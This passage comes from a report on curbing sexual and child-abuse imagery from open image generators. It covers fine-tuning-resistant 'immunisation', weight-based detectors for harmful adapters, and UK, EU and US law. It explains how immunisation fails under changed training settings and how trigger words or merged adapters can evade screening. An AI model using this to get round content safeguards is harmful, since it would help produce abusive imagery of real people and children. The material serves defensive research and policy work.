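in the worst direction. With $\kappa = 3$ the distance halves at every step. With $\kappa = 100$, halving it takes 35 steps. A developer can therefore slow harmful training by raising the condition number for the harmful data while keeping it low for everything else.

For linear models, whether this is possible depends on the angle between the main directions in which the harmful data and the original training data vary. If the directions are nearly the same, the developer can do little to obstruct one without obstructing the other. The overlap that lets erased concepts return after innocent training therefore also makes it hard to block them without damaging the model's other abilities. For sexual images the overlap is presumably large, since a model that draws clothed people well already has most of the abilities required.

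The account also shows that this kind of immunisation only delays users, and the delay depends on how they train. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a defence designed around plain gradient descent, which is rarely used to train modern models. The paper acknowledges that the defence is less effective with another optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights).

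### Newer methods and what they withstand

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make an erasure last without damaging the model. One is SHACE, by Li, Xiong and colleagues. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in several ways and found that some of its attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer, hardly changed whatever the model was learning. If an erasure alters these heads, later fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their original state, which may bring the concept back. SHACE therefore leaves 30 of the most stable heads unchanged and makes its changes elsewhere.

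In the experiment with guns and a dog, the rate rose from 0% to 6% with SHACE and from 2% to 24% with ESD. On a harder test, which searches for prompts that bring out the concept, it rose from 10% to 16% with SHACE and from 20% to 51% with ESD. SHACE's erasure also persisted when fine-tuning was increased from 200 to 600 steps, and under two training methods that were not used to choose the heads.

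SHACE reduced image quality only slightly for ordinary users. On a standard measure where lower is better, it scored 32.1, against 31.2 for a version that protected no heads and 32.8 to 35.9 for the other erasure methods in the comparison. This result is better supported than the explanation in terms of stable heads. Protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable, kept the basic rate after fine-tuning at 4%, slightly below SHACE's 6%. Only the harder test favoured the stable heads, with a rate of 16% against 42% for the random heads and 38% for the least stable.

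Training for 600 steps on four pictures of a dog reasonably imitates a hobbyist personalising a model, but it is far less training than went into a derivative like Illustrious, which learned from millions of pictures. The training also didn't include the erased subject. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor comparable methods can guarantee protection against someone who trains on the erased concept itself.

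*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also tries to place the erasure where later training won't disturb it. Its method identifies the directions in the weights that the retained concepts use and changes the weights only along the remaining ones. This takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. Meta-Unlearning, a rival method that simulates attacks much as IMMA does, takes about two hours on much larger hardware and, according to the same paper, damages legitimate fine-tuning as well as malicious fine-tuning. The paper says its method guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. That seems too strong, because a user who trains on the erased concept can move the weights in any direction, including those used for the erasure.

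*GIFT* (2025) aims to make models resist retraining on forbidden material, and adds a step that preserves their quality on safe concepts. It reports better resistance than ESD or IMMA for objects, art styles and sexual content.

### When the user trains differently

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four published defences. Three were for image generators: IMMA; MIMA, which extends IMMA to several concepts at once; and CLAMP, a 2026 method designed to last through thousands of fine-tuning steps. Chris Thomas, one of the researchers, had also helped to develop CLAMP. The forbidden capability was imitating particular artists' styles, a harmless stand-in for abusive content.

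The researchers first retrained each model in the way its defenders had anticipated. They then changed the training data, the training procedure and the starting weights, one at a time. Their score is the percentage by which protection reduced the resemblance to the artist's work, so zero means the protection had no effect.

Under the expected procedure, the average score across five artists was 20 for IMMA and 30 for CLAMP. Changing one training setting reduced these to about 3 and 9. MIMA, tested on groups of artists, fell from 21 to −5, so the immunised models learned the styles slightly better than unprotected models did. CLAMP kept much of its effect for one of the five artists, but a developer couldn't have known in advance which one.

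A defence can fail this way because the developer optimises against a simulation. The outer step searches for weights that make one particular course of training fail, and nothing in it blocks courses that the simulation left out. A test that repeats the simulated recipe therefore gives a good score without showing whether the defence resists other methods. IMMA's original evaluation did include some variety, since immunisation against DreamBooth also worked against Textual Inversion and vice versa, but these two methods are a small sample of what people do with a downloaded model.

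Li, Wang and colleagues immunised the models again, this time simulating the changed setting that the user would later choose. In nine of ten cases, the score was still less than half of what it had been under the original procedure. Simulating five different captions did not prevent the loss from a change of caption either. Better simulations may still help, and the study did not include GIFT, which is not tied to one training method. But the developer has to choose the weights once, before release, while users can try again as often as they like and share whatever works.

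All of these image-generation results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. There is hardly any public evidence on whether they hold for FLUX, which has a different architecture and whose developer could not directly measure its resistance to fine-tuning.

### The older weights

Even if someone invented a reliable immunisation, it would protect only the models released with it. Henderson and colleagues noted that access controls fail if an equally capable open model exists, because malicious users can turn to that one. Their own proposal has the same weakness. It aims to make retraining so expensive that an adversary would prefer to train a model from scratch, but someone who wants explicit pictures can start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or SDXL, which are free to download and have no such protection.

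These older models also improve after release, as people add derivatives, guides and adapters. A user who switched to an immunised model would have to overcome its protection and give up the adapters made for the old one.

Immunisation is therefore most useful when a new model can do something that no older open model can, as with the open video generators of 2025. A developer with a similar advance could keep the new capability from some offenders for a while, if the defence withstood more than one training method and no competitor released an unprotected equivalent.

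## Screening shared adapters from their weights

Adapters for older, unprotected models will keep working, so any platform that hosts them has to decide which ones to accept. Hash matching catches only files that someone has already identified. In 2026, two research teams showed that a program can infer much about an adapter's training data without generating an image.

### The limits of labels and test pictures

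Most of what a platform knows about an adapter comes from the uploader or from the software that trained it. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 adapters and found that 21% came from a training program that records detailed settings and information about the pictures and captions, while 45% came from one that records little beyond the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. Uploaders can also alter or omit this information.

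An adapter can appear harmless until a prompt contains a particular word. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 openly showed the full combination of settings that the team associates with this kind of concealment. This count includes only adapters whose uploaders left the evidence in the file, so it is a poor guide to how many uploaders hid it.

A platform could instead generate pictures with each adapter and inspect them. This works for a few hundred models, but *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Civitai that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month. Testers also find only what they think to ask for, and *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) points out that the prompts that produce harmful pictures may be disguised. If testers do find the right prompts,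 someone may have to look at the harmful pictures.

Testing an adapter for CSAM by generating images is usually a crime, even for researchers in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute notes that British law also prohibits generating such material with any tool. An earlier auditing method generated no images but needed sample images of the forbidden subject, which auditors can't lawfully use for CSAM either.

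### Gaussian probing

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn published a method called Gaussian probing in April 2026. It addresses a narrow question, which is whether someone trained an adapter directly on a given category of material. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Fill a latent grid with random noise, as in ordinary generation, but supply no prompt.
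3. Run the denoising steps and record the activations, the numbers that selected layers of the network produce along the way.
4. Repeat with many different grids of noise and average the results.
5. Pass the average to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters of known types.

The program never expands a grid into a picture. In symbols, the summary of an adapter $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

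where $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ grids of noise, $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of activations at step $t$. An adapter that specialises a model in explicit pictures should change how the network processes noise even without a prompt. Averaging reduces the effect of any particular grid and leaves the adapter's general effect. The summary also has the same length whatever the adapter's rank, so a classifier can compare adapters that differ in size.

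Suriyakumar and colleagues decided not to search for inputs that separate harmful adapters from harmless ones better than random noise does. They reasoned that the search might lead to inputs that generate CSAM, and that a court might treat the search as an attempt to generate it.

They first tested the method on adult pornography. They trained 1,000 adapters on explicit pictures and 1,000 on ordinary ones, varying the training settings at random so that a classifier could not rely on them. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adapters' raw weights. Both classifiers were nearly perfect when the test adapters were trained on the same picture collections as the training adapters.

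A harder test used adapters from one explicit and one ordinary collection that had been left out of the classifier's training. Both methods still did well. Gaussian probing was better on SDXL, and raw weights on the other two base models.

Raw weights did better than probing on unfamiliar collections, and Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that they did so by picking up peculiarities of particular collections. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, raw weights could distinguish adapters trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, while probing barely could. This shows that probing responds more to the type of content. It doesn't fully explain the advantage of raw weights, because the peculiarities of familiar collections should have been little help on unfamiliar ones.

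An experiment with about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai supports probing more strongly. Makers of explicit adapters tended to use higher ranks and learning rates, so a classifier could partly identify these adapters by the size of their weight changes. The researchers therefore rescaled every layer's change to the same size and tested both classifiers again.

The performance measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen explicit adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. After rescaling, the AUROC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while for probing it rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

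### The test on real CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the method on 126 adapters specialised for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations. They compared these with about 1,000 ordinary and explicit adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter. The fourth column below, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the true miss rate at which a test would still show no misses about one time in twenty.

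| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Found | Miss rate the result can't rule out | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.21% |

*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, reports this as "100 percent accuracy". That figure applies only to the CSAM adapters and excludes false alarms. On FLUX, the method also flagged 1.90% of the adapters for adult pornography, though some of those may have been trained on CSAM. Security restrictions limited the FLUX test to four grids of noise per adapter, compared with 512 for the other models, which may have made its results less precise.

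A larger uncertainty is where the adapters came from. The ordinary and explicit ones came from Civitai, and the paper deliberately withholds the source of the CSAM adapters. If they came from a different community, its members may have trained in similar ways or favoured certain versions of the base model, and the classifier could have learned to recognise those patterns. The earlier experiments make this less likely, since probing was fairly insensitive to such differences, but they do not rule it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the results show the classes can be separated under these conditions but do not guarantee near-perfect detection in use.

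### Reading an adapter's leading direction

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a different method, which doesn't run the image generator. An adapter adds a correction $\Delta W = BA$ to a layer's weights, and the method looks for the main thing this correction adds to the layer's output.

The simplest correction has only one direction:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^\top$$

When the layer receives an input $x$, this correction changes its output by $w$ multiplied by $\gamma$ and by $a^\top x$, which measures how closely the input matches a cue, $a$. The closer the match, the more of the direction $w$ the adapter adds to the output. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $a = (1, 0, 2)$ and $\gamma = 2$, then

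$$\Delta W = 2\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0 & 12\\ 8 & 0 & 16\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is a multiple of $(3, 4)$. Halving or doubling the whole matrix changes the multiples, but the columns still lie along the same line. A program can therefore recover the direction of $w$, here $(0.6, 0.8)$ when scaled to length one, without knowing $\gamma$. A different cue would also leave this direction unchanged. Reversing both $w$ and $a$ gives the same matrix, so the method treats a direction and its opposite as equivalent.

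Real corrections have several directions. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into a sum of such one-direction pieces, from strongest to weakest:

$$BA = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Africa and colleagues keep only $u_1$, the output direction of the strongest piece, from each cross-attention layer they use. They join these directions into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and train a simple classifier to match lists to subjects. An ordinary processor can do all of this, whereas Gaussian probing with 512 grids takes roughly as much computation per adapter as denoising several hundred pictures. The difference could matter on a platform that receives thousands of uploads a day.

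The main benchmark contained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one harmless subject from seven categories: faces of different ages, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and types of land cover. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.976. With shuffled labels, it fell to 0.50, as expected if the original result came from the weights. Keeping the three strongest directions instead of one improved the result only slightly. A classifier that used only the size of each layer's correction reached 0.850.

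A classifier with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. When this one had to assign each adapter to a single category, its average accuracy across the categories was about 76%. It often confused visually similar subjects, such as birds and scenes. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks adapters, so a platform would still have to choose a score above which to act.

Africa and colleagues also ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the benchmark, and it scored slightly higher, at 0.986. Combining the two methods raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995. The methods seem to make partly different mistakes, so a platform might benefit from using both.

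### Age as a substitute for abuse

The test most relevant to CSAM used 300 adapters trained on AI-generated faces of adults, youths or children. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. None of the adapters involved sexual content. Age was the closest property that Africa and colleagues could lawfully and ethically test, much as Creţu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in in their study of data filtering.

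A detector trained this way identifies adapters that depict children, and many of those are lawful, such as one made to illustrate a picture book or to create portraits of the maker's daughter. A platform could add a second detector for sexual content, but no published test shows whether the two together would identify an adapter trained on CSAM.

The age detector responded sensibly to mixtures it had not seen in training. Africa and colleagues made 270 adapters from collections in which 10% to 90% of the pictures showed children. The detector's score for children rose steadily with their share of the pictures and passed the midpoint of its scale at about 55%. A platform that acted only on scores above the midpoint would miss many adapters made from collections in which a minority of the pictures showed children.

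The researchers also trained adapters that showed the age they had learned only when a prompt included a trigger word. The detector's average AUROC fell to 0.83 on these adapters, but it was still 0.96 for children. The researchers compare the average with a chance level of 0.33, although chance for AUROC is 0.5. Even compared with 0.5, the results show that the trigger word did not hide the learned age well from the detector.

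It is less clear how well the age result would hold for other pictures, because all the faces came from one collection. Birds appeared in two unrelated collections, which allowed a stricter test. When the classifier was trained on both collections, its AUROC for recognising bird adapters was 0.957. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, the AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. If age behaves similarly, the age figure of 0.993 is considerably too optimistic for adapters made from photographs of all kinds.

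### What a flag would mean

Harmful adapters are probably a small minority of the files on a public platform, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector finds 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful adapters and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. It would wrongly flag about 4,200 adapters at the false-alarm rate that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured for ordinary FLUX adapters.

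For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test, because a detector that made no mistakes on 3,000 harmless adapters could still have a true rate of about 0.1%. The age detector of Africa and colleagues gave no confident wrong answers on 627 adapters unrelated to age. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still be nearly 0.5%, which would produce almost 500 false flags in the example.

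The same detector would be much more informative on a suspect's computer. If 100 of 1,000 files were harmful, it would flag 99 of them and only 9 harmless ones. These methods might therefore be more useful to police than to a platform, at least if the detector were as accurate on the suspect's files as it was on Civitai's adapters.

A flag is more useful to a platform for deciding what to review than for deleting files automatically. Reviewers still could not generate a test picture, but they could read the adapter's page and training record, look at other files from the same account and run the other detector. If that detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 999 false flags to about 10 and lose only one of the 99 correct ones. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since both detectors measure the effects of the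 same weights.

A platform would also need to know whether a detector misses abuse of some groups more often than others. In November 2026, OpenAI published error rates for a new tool that detects CSAM in pictures. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, in OpenAI's tests, the tool's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They argue that such figures help organisations decide where to set a threshold and when to involve a human reviewer. Neither study of adapters breaks down its results by race, and neither could have done so reliably with only 18 to 74 CSAM adapters for each base model.

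Some decisions about a threshold are matters of policy. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that a platform might allow adapters for adult content but none that sexualise children. They warn that automated screening could drift into censorship without clear rules and human oversight. A platform could also use the same detector to remove lawful pornography if a payment processor or a government demanded it.

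### Merges, combinations and private files

Both methods examine one adapter at a time and look for signs of what its maker trained it on. If a user merges several adapters into one file, the leading direction of the merged adapter may come from a harmless component. Africa and colleagues show mathematically that keeping several directions helps only if the harmful one remains among the strongest. They didn't test their detector on merged or repeatedly fine-tuned adapters.

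Combining separate files is a more basic problem, because each may be acceptable by itself. Civitai's old catalogue showed that a model of a real person and a model for pornography can together produce pornography of that person, which neither model's page advertises. Screening each upload for its training material can't prevent this. A company that runs the generator can check which adapters a customer has chosen to use together, but not after the customer downloads them.

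Both methods also need to be adapted to each base model. The detectors that Africa and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 do not work on FLUX adapters, though the team could train new ones in the same way. Training new detectors is easy enough with harmless pictures, but Gaussian probing was tested with real CSAM adapters as training examples, and few of those will exist for a new base model when it comes out. Neither study tested its method on full derivative models.

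Neither method can stop people from exchanging files that no platform receives. The 202 abusive models that British analysts found on one dark web forum would not have gone through an upload check. Investigators who obtain such files can use either method even if the files lack descriptions, as private files often do. Africa and colleagues say they hope law enforcement agencies will evaluate their method.

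No hosting platform appears to have announced that it uses either method. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that organisations might begin deploying theirs with Thorn, and asked researchers to report weaknesses privately so that the team could fix them first. Africa and colleagues withheld the details of two evasion techniques that worked moderately well. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to prevent CSAM in its own generator, but still relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful downloadable models.

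## Laws on models, their makers and their hosts

The law determines whether a platform must act when a detector flags an adapter. Legislators wrote most laws on abusive imagery with pictures in mind, so they cover the pictures an adapter produces but don't clearly cover the adapter itself. In 2026 Britain and the European Union adopted rules on the tools as well. American federal law has dealt mainly with the pictures.

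| Law | What it attaches to | Who can be liable | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating or requesting sexual fakes of adults | The image | Creator or requester | 6 February 2026 |
| UK offence on tools for sexual fakes of adults | The tool, including a model file | Maker, adapter or supplier | 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on tools for CSAM | The tool, including a model file | Maker, adapter, supplier or possessor | No date set as of late August 2026 |
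| EU ban on systems for NCII and CSAM | The AI system | Supplier or professional user | 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The model | Base developer, or someone who modifies the model heavily | 2 August 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | The published image | Publisher, or a platform that ignores a valid request | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms |
| US child abuse and obscenity law | The image | Producer, distributor and usually possessor | Long-standing |

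### Britain's offence for CSAM generators

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, British law prohibited making, possessing or distributing AI CSAM but not the fine-tuned models that produce it, according to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act. Someone could keep an adapter trained on a victim's photographs, delete the photographs, and have no illegal image on the computer. The factsheet mentions one web page that linked to models of 128 named victims.

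Prosecutors would have struggled to argue that such a model is a collection of images. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case from November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because they did not store those pictures. A criminal court might reason differently about an adapter trained on a few photographs of one child, but Parliament chose not to leave the question to the courts.

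Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence covers adapters, merged models and websites that run either. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence depends on the use for which someone made or adapted the tool. It covers a derivative of SDXL trained to produce CSAM but not SDXL itself, because Stability AI did not make the model for that purpose, even though offenders can adapt it.

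In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers tools for making "prohibited images" of children, a category that includes some drawings. The Act's Scottish version covers only tools for making photographs or images that look like photographs. An anime adapter specialised in sexual drawings of children could therefore be illegal in England but not, under this offence, in Scotland.

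People charged with possession have a defence if they prove that someone sent them the file without being asked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. They also have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The second defence matters for merged models because someone who downloads a finished merge usually has no direct way to find out what went into it. Other defences cover people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

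A hosting platform commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. It could lose that protection by ignoring a credible report. Because the exemption depends on not knowing, this part of the law gives a host little reason to look for illegal files. A platform that screens adapters by examining their weights will learn things that a less careful competitor does not. A flag from an imperfect detector probably does not amount to knowledge by itself, but the platform would find it hard to explain why nobody reviewed the flagged file.

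Section 77 sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. That would cover the administrators of a dark web forum where members exchange models, but not an ordinary host without that intention.

Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but in late August the official text still listed sections 72 and 77 as not in force. Under the Act, the Secretary of State decides when section 72 takes effect, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set their own dates for the equivalent offences.

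### Sexual fakes of adults

Britain moved faster on fakes of adults. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought two offences into force on 6 February: creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, and requesting one. Someone who generates such an image at home can commit the first offence without showing it to anyone. The second could apply to people who ask strangers on 4chan for such images of someone they know, even though most never receive one.

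Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence, since 29 June, to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing the tool is not an offence, unlike possessing a CSAM generator under section 72. Hosts have the same exemption as for CSAM generators.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the tool for this use. This could help with the loophole in Civitai's old rules, which allowed a model of an actress if its example pictures were acceptable. A court can look beyond the model's page to the file's name, the forum where its maker advertised it and the rest of the account. It would still have difficulty with a fan's adapter for ordinary portraits. The adapter works just as well with an explicit model, but its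 maker may never have intended that.

The section applies to acts abroad by UK nationals and by bodies formed under UK law. This extension does not cover a foreign hobbyist who uploads an adapter from abroad, though prosecutors might argue that the hobbyist supplied it in England. The Home Office's October guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes the offence as covering "nudification tools".

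Because the offences started on different dates, Britain for a time had a specific offence in force for supplying a tool that digitally undresses women but none for supplying a model optimised for CSAM. The first offence did not cover such models because a purported intimate image has to appear to show an adult. Prosecutors could charge suppliers with the general offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, but those offences do not make it illegal simply to possess a model.

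### Researchers, testers and lawful adult work

A broad offence covering model files could also apply to people who study the files or use them to make lawful pornography. The government's factsheet says the CSAM offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models specifically to make such material. Section 72's wording supports this for companies like Black Forest Labs, since nobody could reasonably think they made a general image generator to produce CSAM.

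The reply is less reassuring for researchers. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed real CSAM adapters to test their detector. A British team that did the same could be charged, and would then have to prove that it was preventing or detecting crime. Testing a model by generating images carries a further risk, because the images are illegal too. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a speaker argued for a testing defence because it would let companies find weaknesses in their models and design out harmful output.

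Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create such a defence for people the government authorises. They could test whether somebody had adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, which would help investigators with a suspicious adapter, or whether an ordinary tool can produce it. Creţu and colleagues could only approximate the second test, using images of children in glasses as a proxy. The defence can cover intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the IWF as possible testers.

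This power has been in force since 29 June, but it protects a tester only once the government has made regulations and then authorised that tester. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations under the procedure described in the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The government can attach conditions and charge fees. A charity with an established role would probably meet these requirements more easily than a university group with a new idea.

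Section 99 deals with adult work through its definitions and defences. The offence concerns images of a person, so a model that draws only invented adults should fall outside it. Someone who makes a tool for sexual images of real people has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. A company that runs a model for a consenting performer could check identities and inspect requests, but a hobbyist who releases a general undressing model for download can do neither, and a warning on the download page would be a weak defence. The law therefore favours hosted services for making sexual images of real people, even where everyone involved has consented.

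### The European ban

The EU's AI Act originally contained no ban on these tools. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported adding one because existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, dealt mainly with how platforms spread the images. The EU added the ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December.

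The EU AI Act's ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a system falls under the ban if it was designed for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because the system lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) adds that the safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse. For CSAM, national law may provide a defence for people acting with a legal right.

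The second route could cover general-purpose tools. An editing application that undresses a person on a plain request, as most models in the Hugging Face audit did, looks like a strong candidate for prohibition even if its maker advertised it for changing backgrounds. Publishing the application's code would not exempt it, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

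It is less certain that the ban covers model weights shared on their own. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A Hugging Face Space is plausibly a system, but an adapter offered only as a download is harder to describe as one. The adapter's maker may also be outside the Act if they share it as a hobby, because the Act defines supplying a system on the EU market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

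The position of hosts is also uncertain. Article 5 of the AI Act, which now contains the ban, prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A site that only stores other people's files does not obviously do any of these. The argument that a host has put a system into service is stronger when Hugging Face runs a user's Space on its own machines, but the Space's author may be the one responsible. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can be liable for illegal content if it knows about it and fails to act, but governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users upload.

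Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized", so enforcement will depend largely on national authorities. The ban does not cover a private person who uses a model at home, because the AI Act does not treat personal, non-professional users as deployers.

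A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm, and gives them until June 2027 to do so. A 2011 directive already covers realistic sexual images of children, but lets states exempt some material that a person produces and keeps privately if no abuse images of real children were used to make it. In February 2024 the Commission proposed a replacement that would expressly include AI-generated material. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to go further and criminalise the use of AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offences. That would bring EU criminal law closer to Britain's section 72.

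### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. Someone who modifies such a model can become a provider, but only if the change is substantial. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 measure the change by the computation used in training. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the guidelines are not binding but show how the authorities intend to apply the law.

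Under the guidelines, an image generator is normally a general-purpose model if training it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. A person who modifies it becomes a provider if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$.

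An NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre processor when Stable Diffusion came out, can perform at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ of the relevant operations per second. In an hour that makes

$$3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}$$

One processor running at full speed would take about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, to reach the threshold. A LoRA that takes an hour to train uses about one thirty-thousandth of that. Full fine-tuning often falls short too. Harubaru spent $3,100 on Waifu Diffusion 1.3, which at a dollar an hour would have bought 3,100 hours of processor time, roughly a tenth of the threshold. Merging models requires no training, so it adds almost nothing toward the threshold.

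Some base models may not qualify as general-purpose models either. The first version of Stable Diffusion reportedly took 150,000 A100 hours to train, which would come to about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations at full speed. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of full speed the total would be about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$, which is below the threshold.

Training computation is a poor measure of harm here. An adapter that reproduces an abuse victim's likeness can take less than an hour to train, while a harmless anime model trained on millions of drawings comes far closer to the threshold. A modifier who exceeds the threshold would have duties only for the modification, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. None of these would require an ordinary modifier to stop the model from producing sexual images. The new ban in Article 5 matters much more for that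 purpose than the rules for general-purpose models.

### American law and the picture

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty.

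The Act gives limited help to a woman who finds an adapter of herself on such a platform. She can demand the removal of a sexual example picture, but the platform could comply and leave the adapter up because it is not a picture. The Act also punishes publishing fakes but not making them, so someone who makes fakes of a neighbour and keeps them private commits no offence under the Act. British law now punishes their creation.

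American law on images of children is stricter but more complicated. Federal law prohibits possessing photographs of real abuse, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The ban on the last group is constitutionally doubtful, because in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on virtual images whose production involved no real child. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by using a separate law on obscene depictions of child abuse, which applies even if the child does not exist.

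*United States v. Anderegg* tested that law. Prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, citing *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

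The ruling concerns obscenity, so it does not protect possession of images of an identifiable child, such as pictures from an adapter trained on a known victim. Production also remained a crime, and generating pictures with an open model on one's own computer is production. The ruling would mainly help someone who received images of invented children from another person and kept them at home.

None of these laws expressly prohibits a model trained to produce CSAM. A prosecutor could argue that such a model meets the federal definition of a "visual depiction", which includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", but legislators presumably meant picture files. An adapter needs a base model, a prompt and random noise to produce an image, and the result differs each time. The argument is more plausible for an adapter that can closely reproduce its training photographs.

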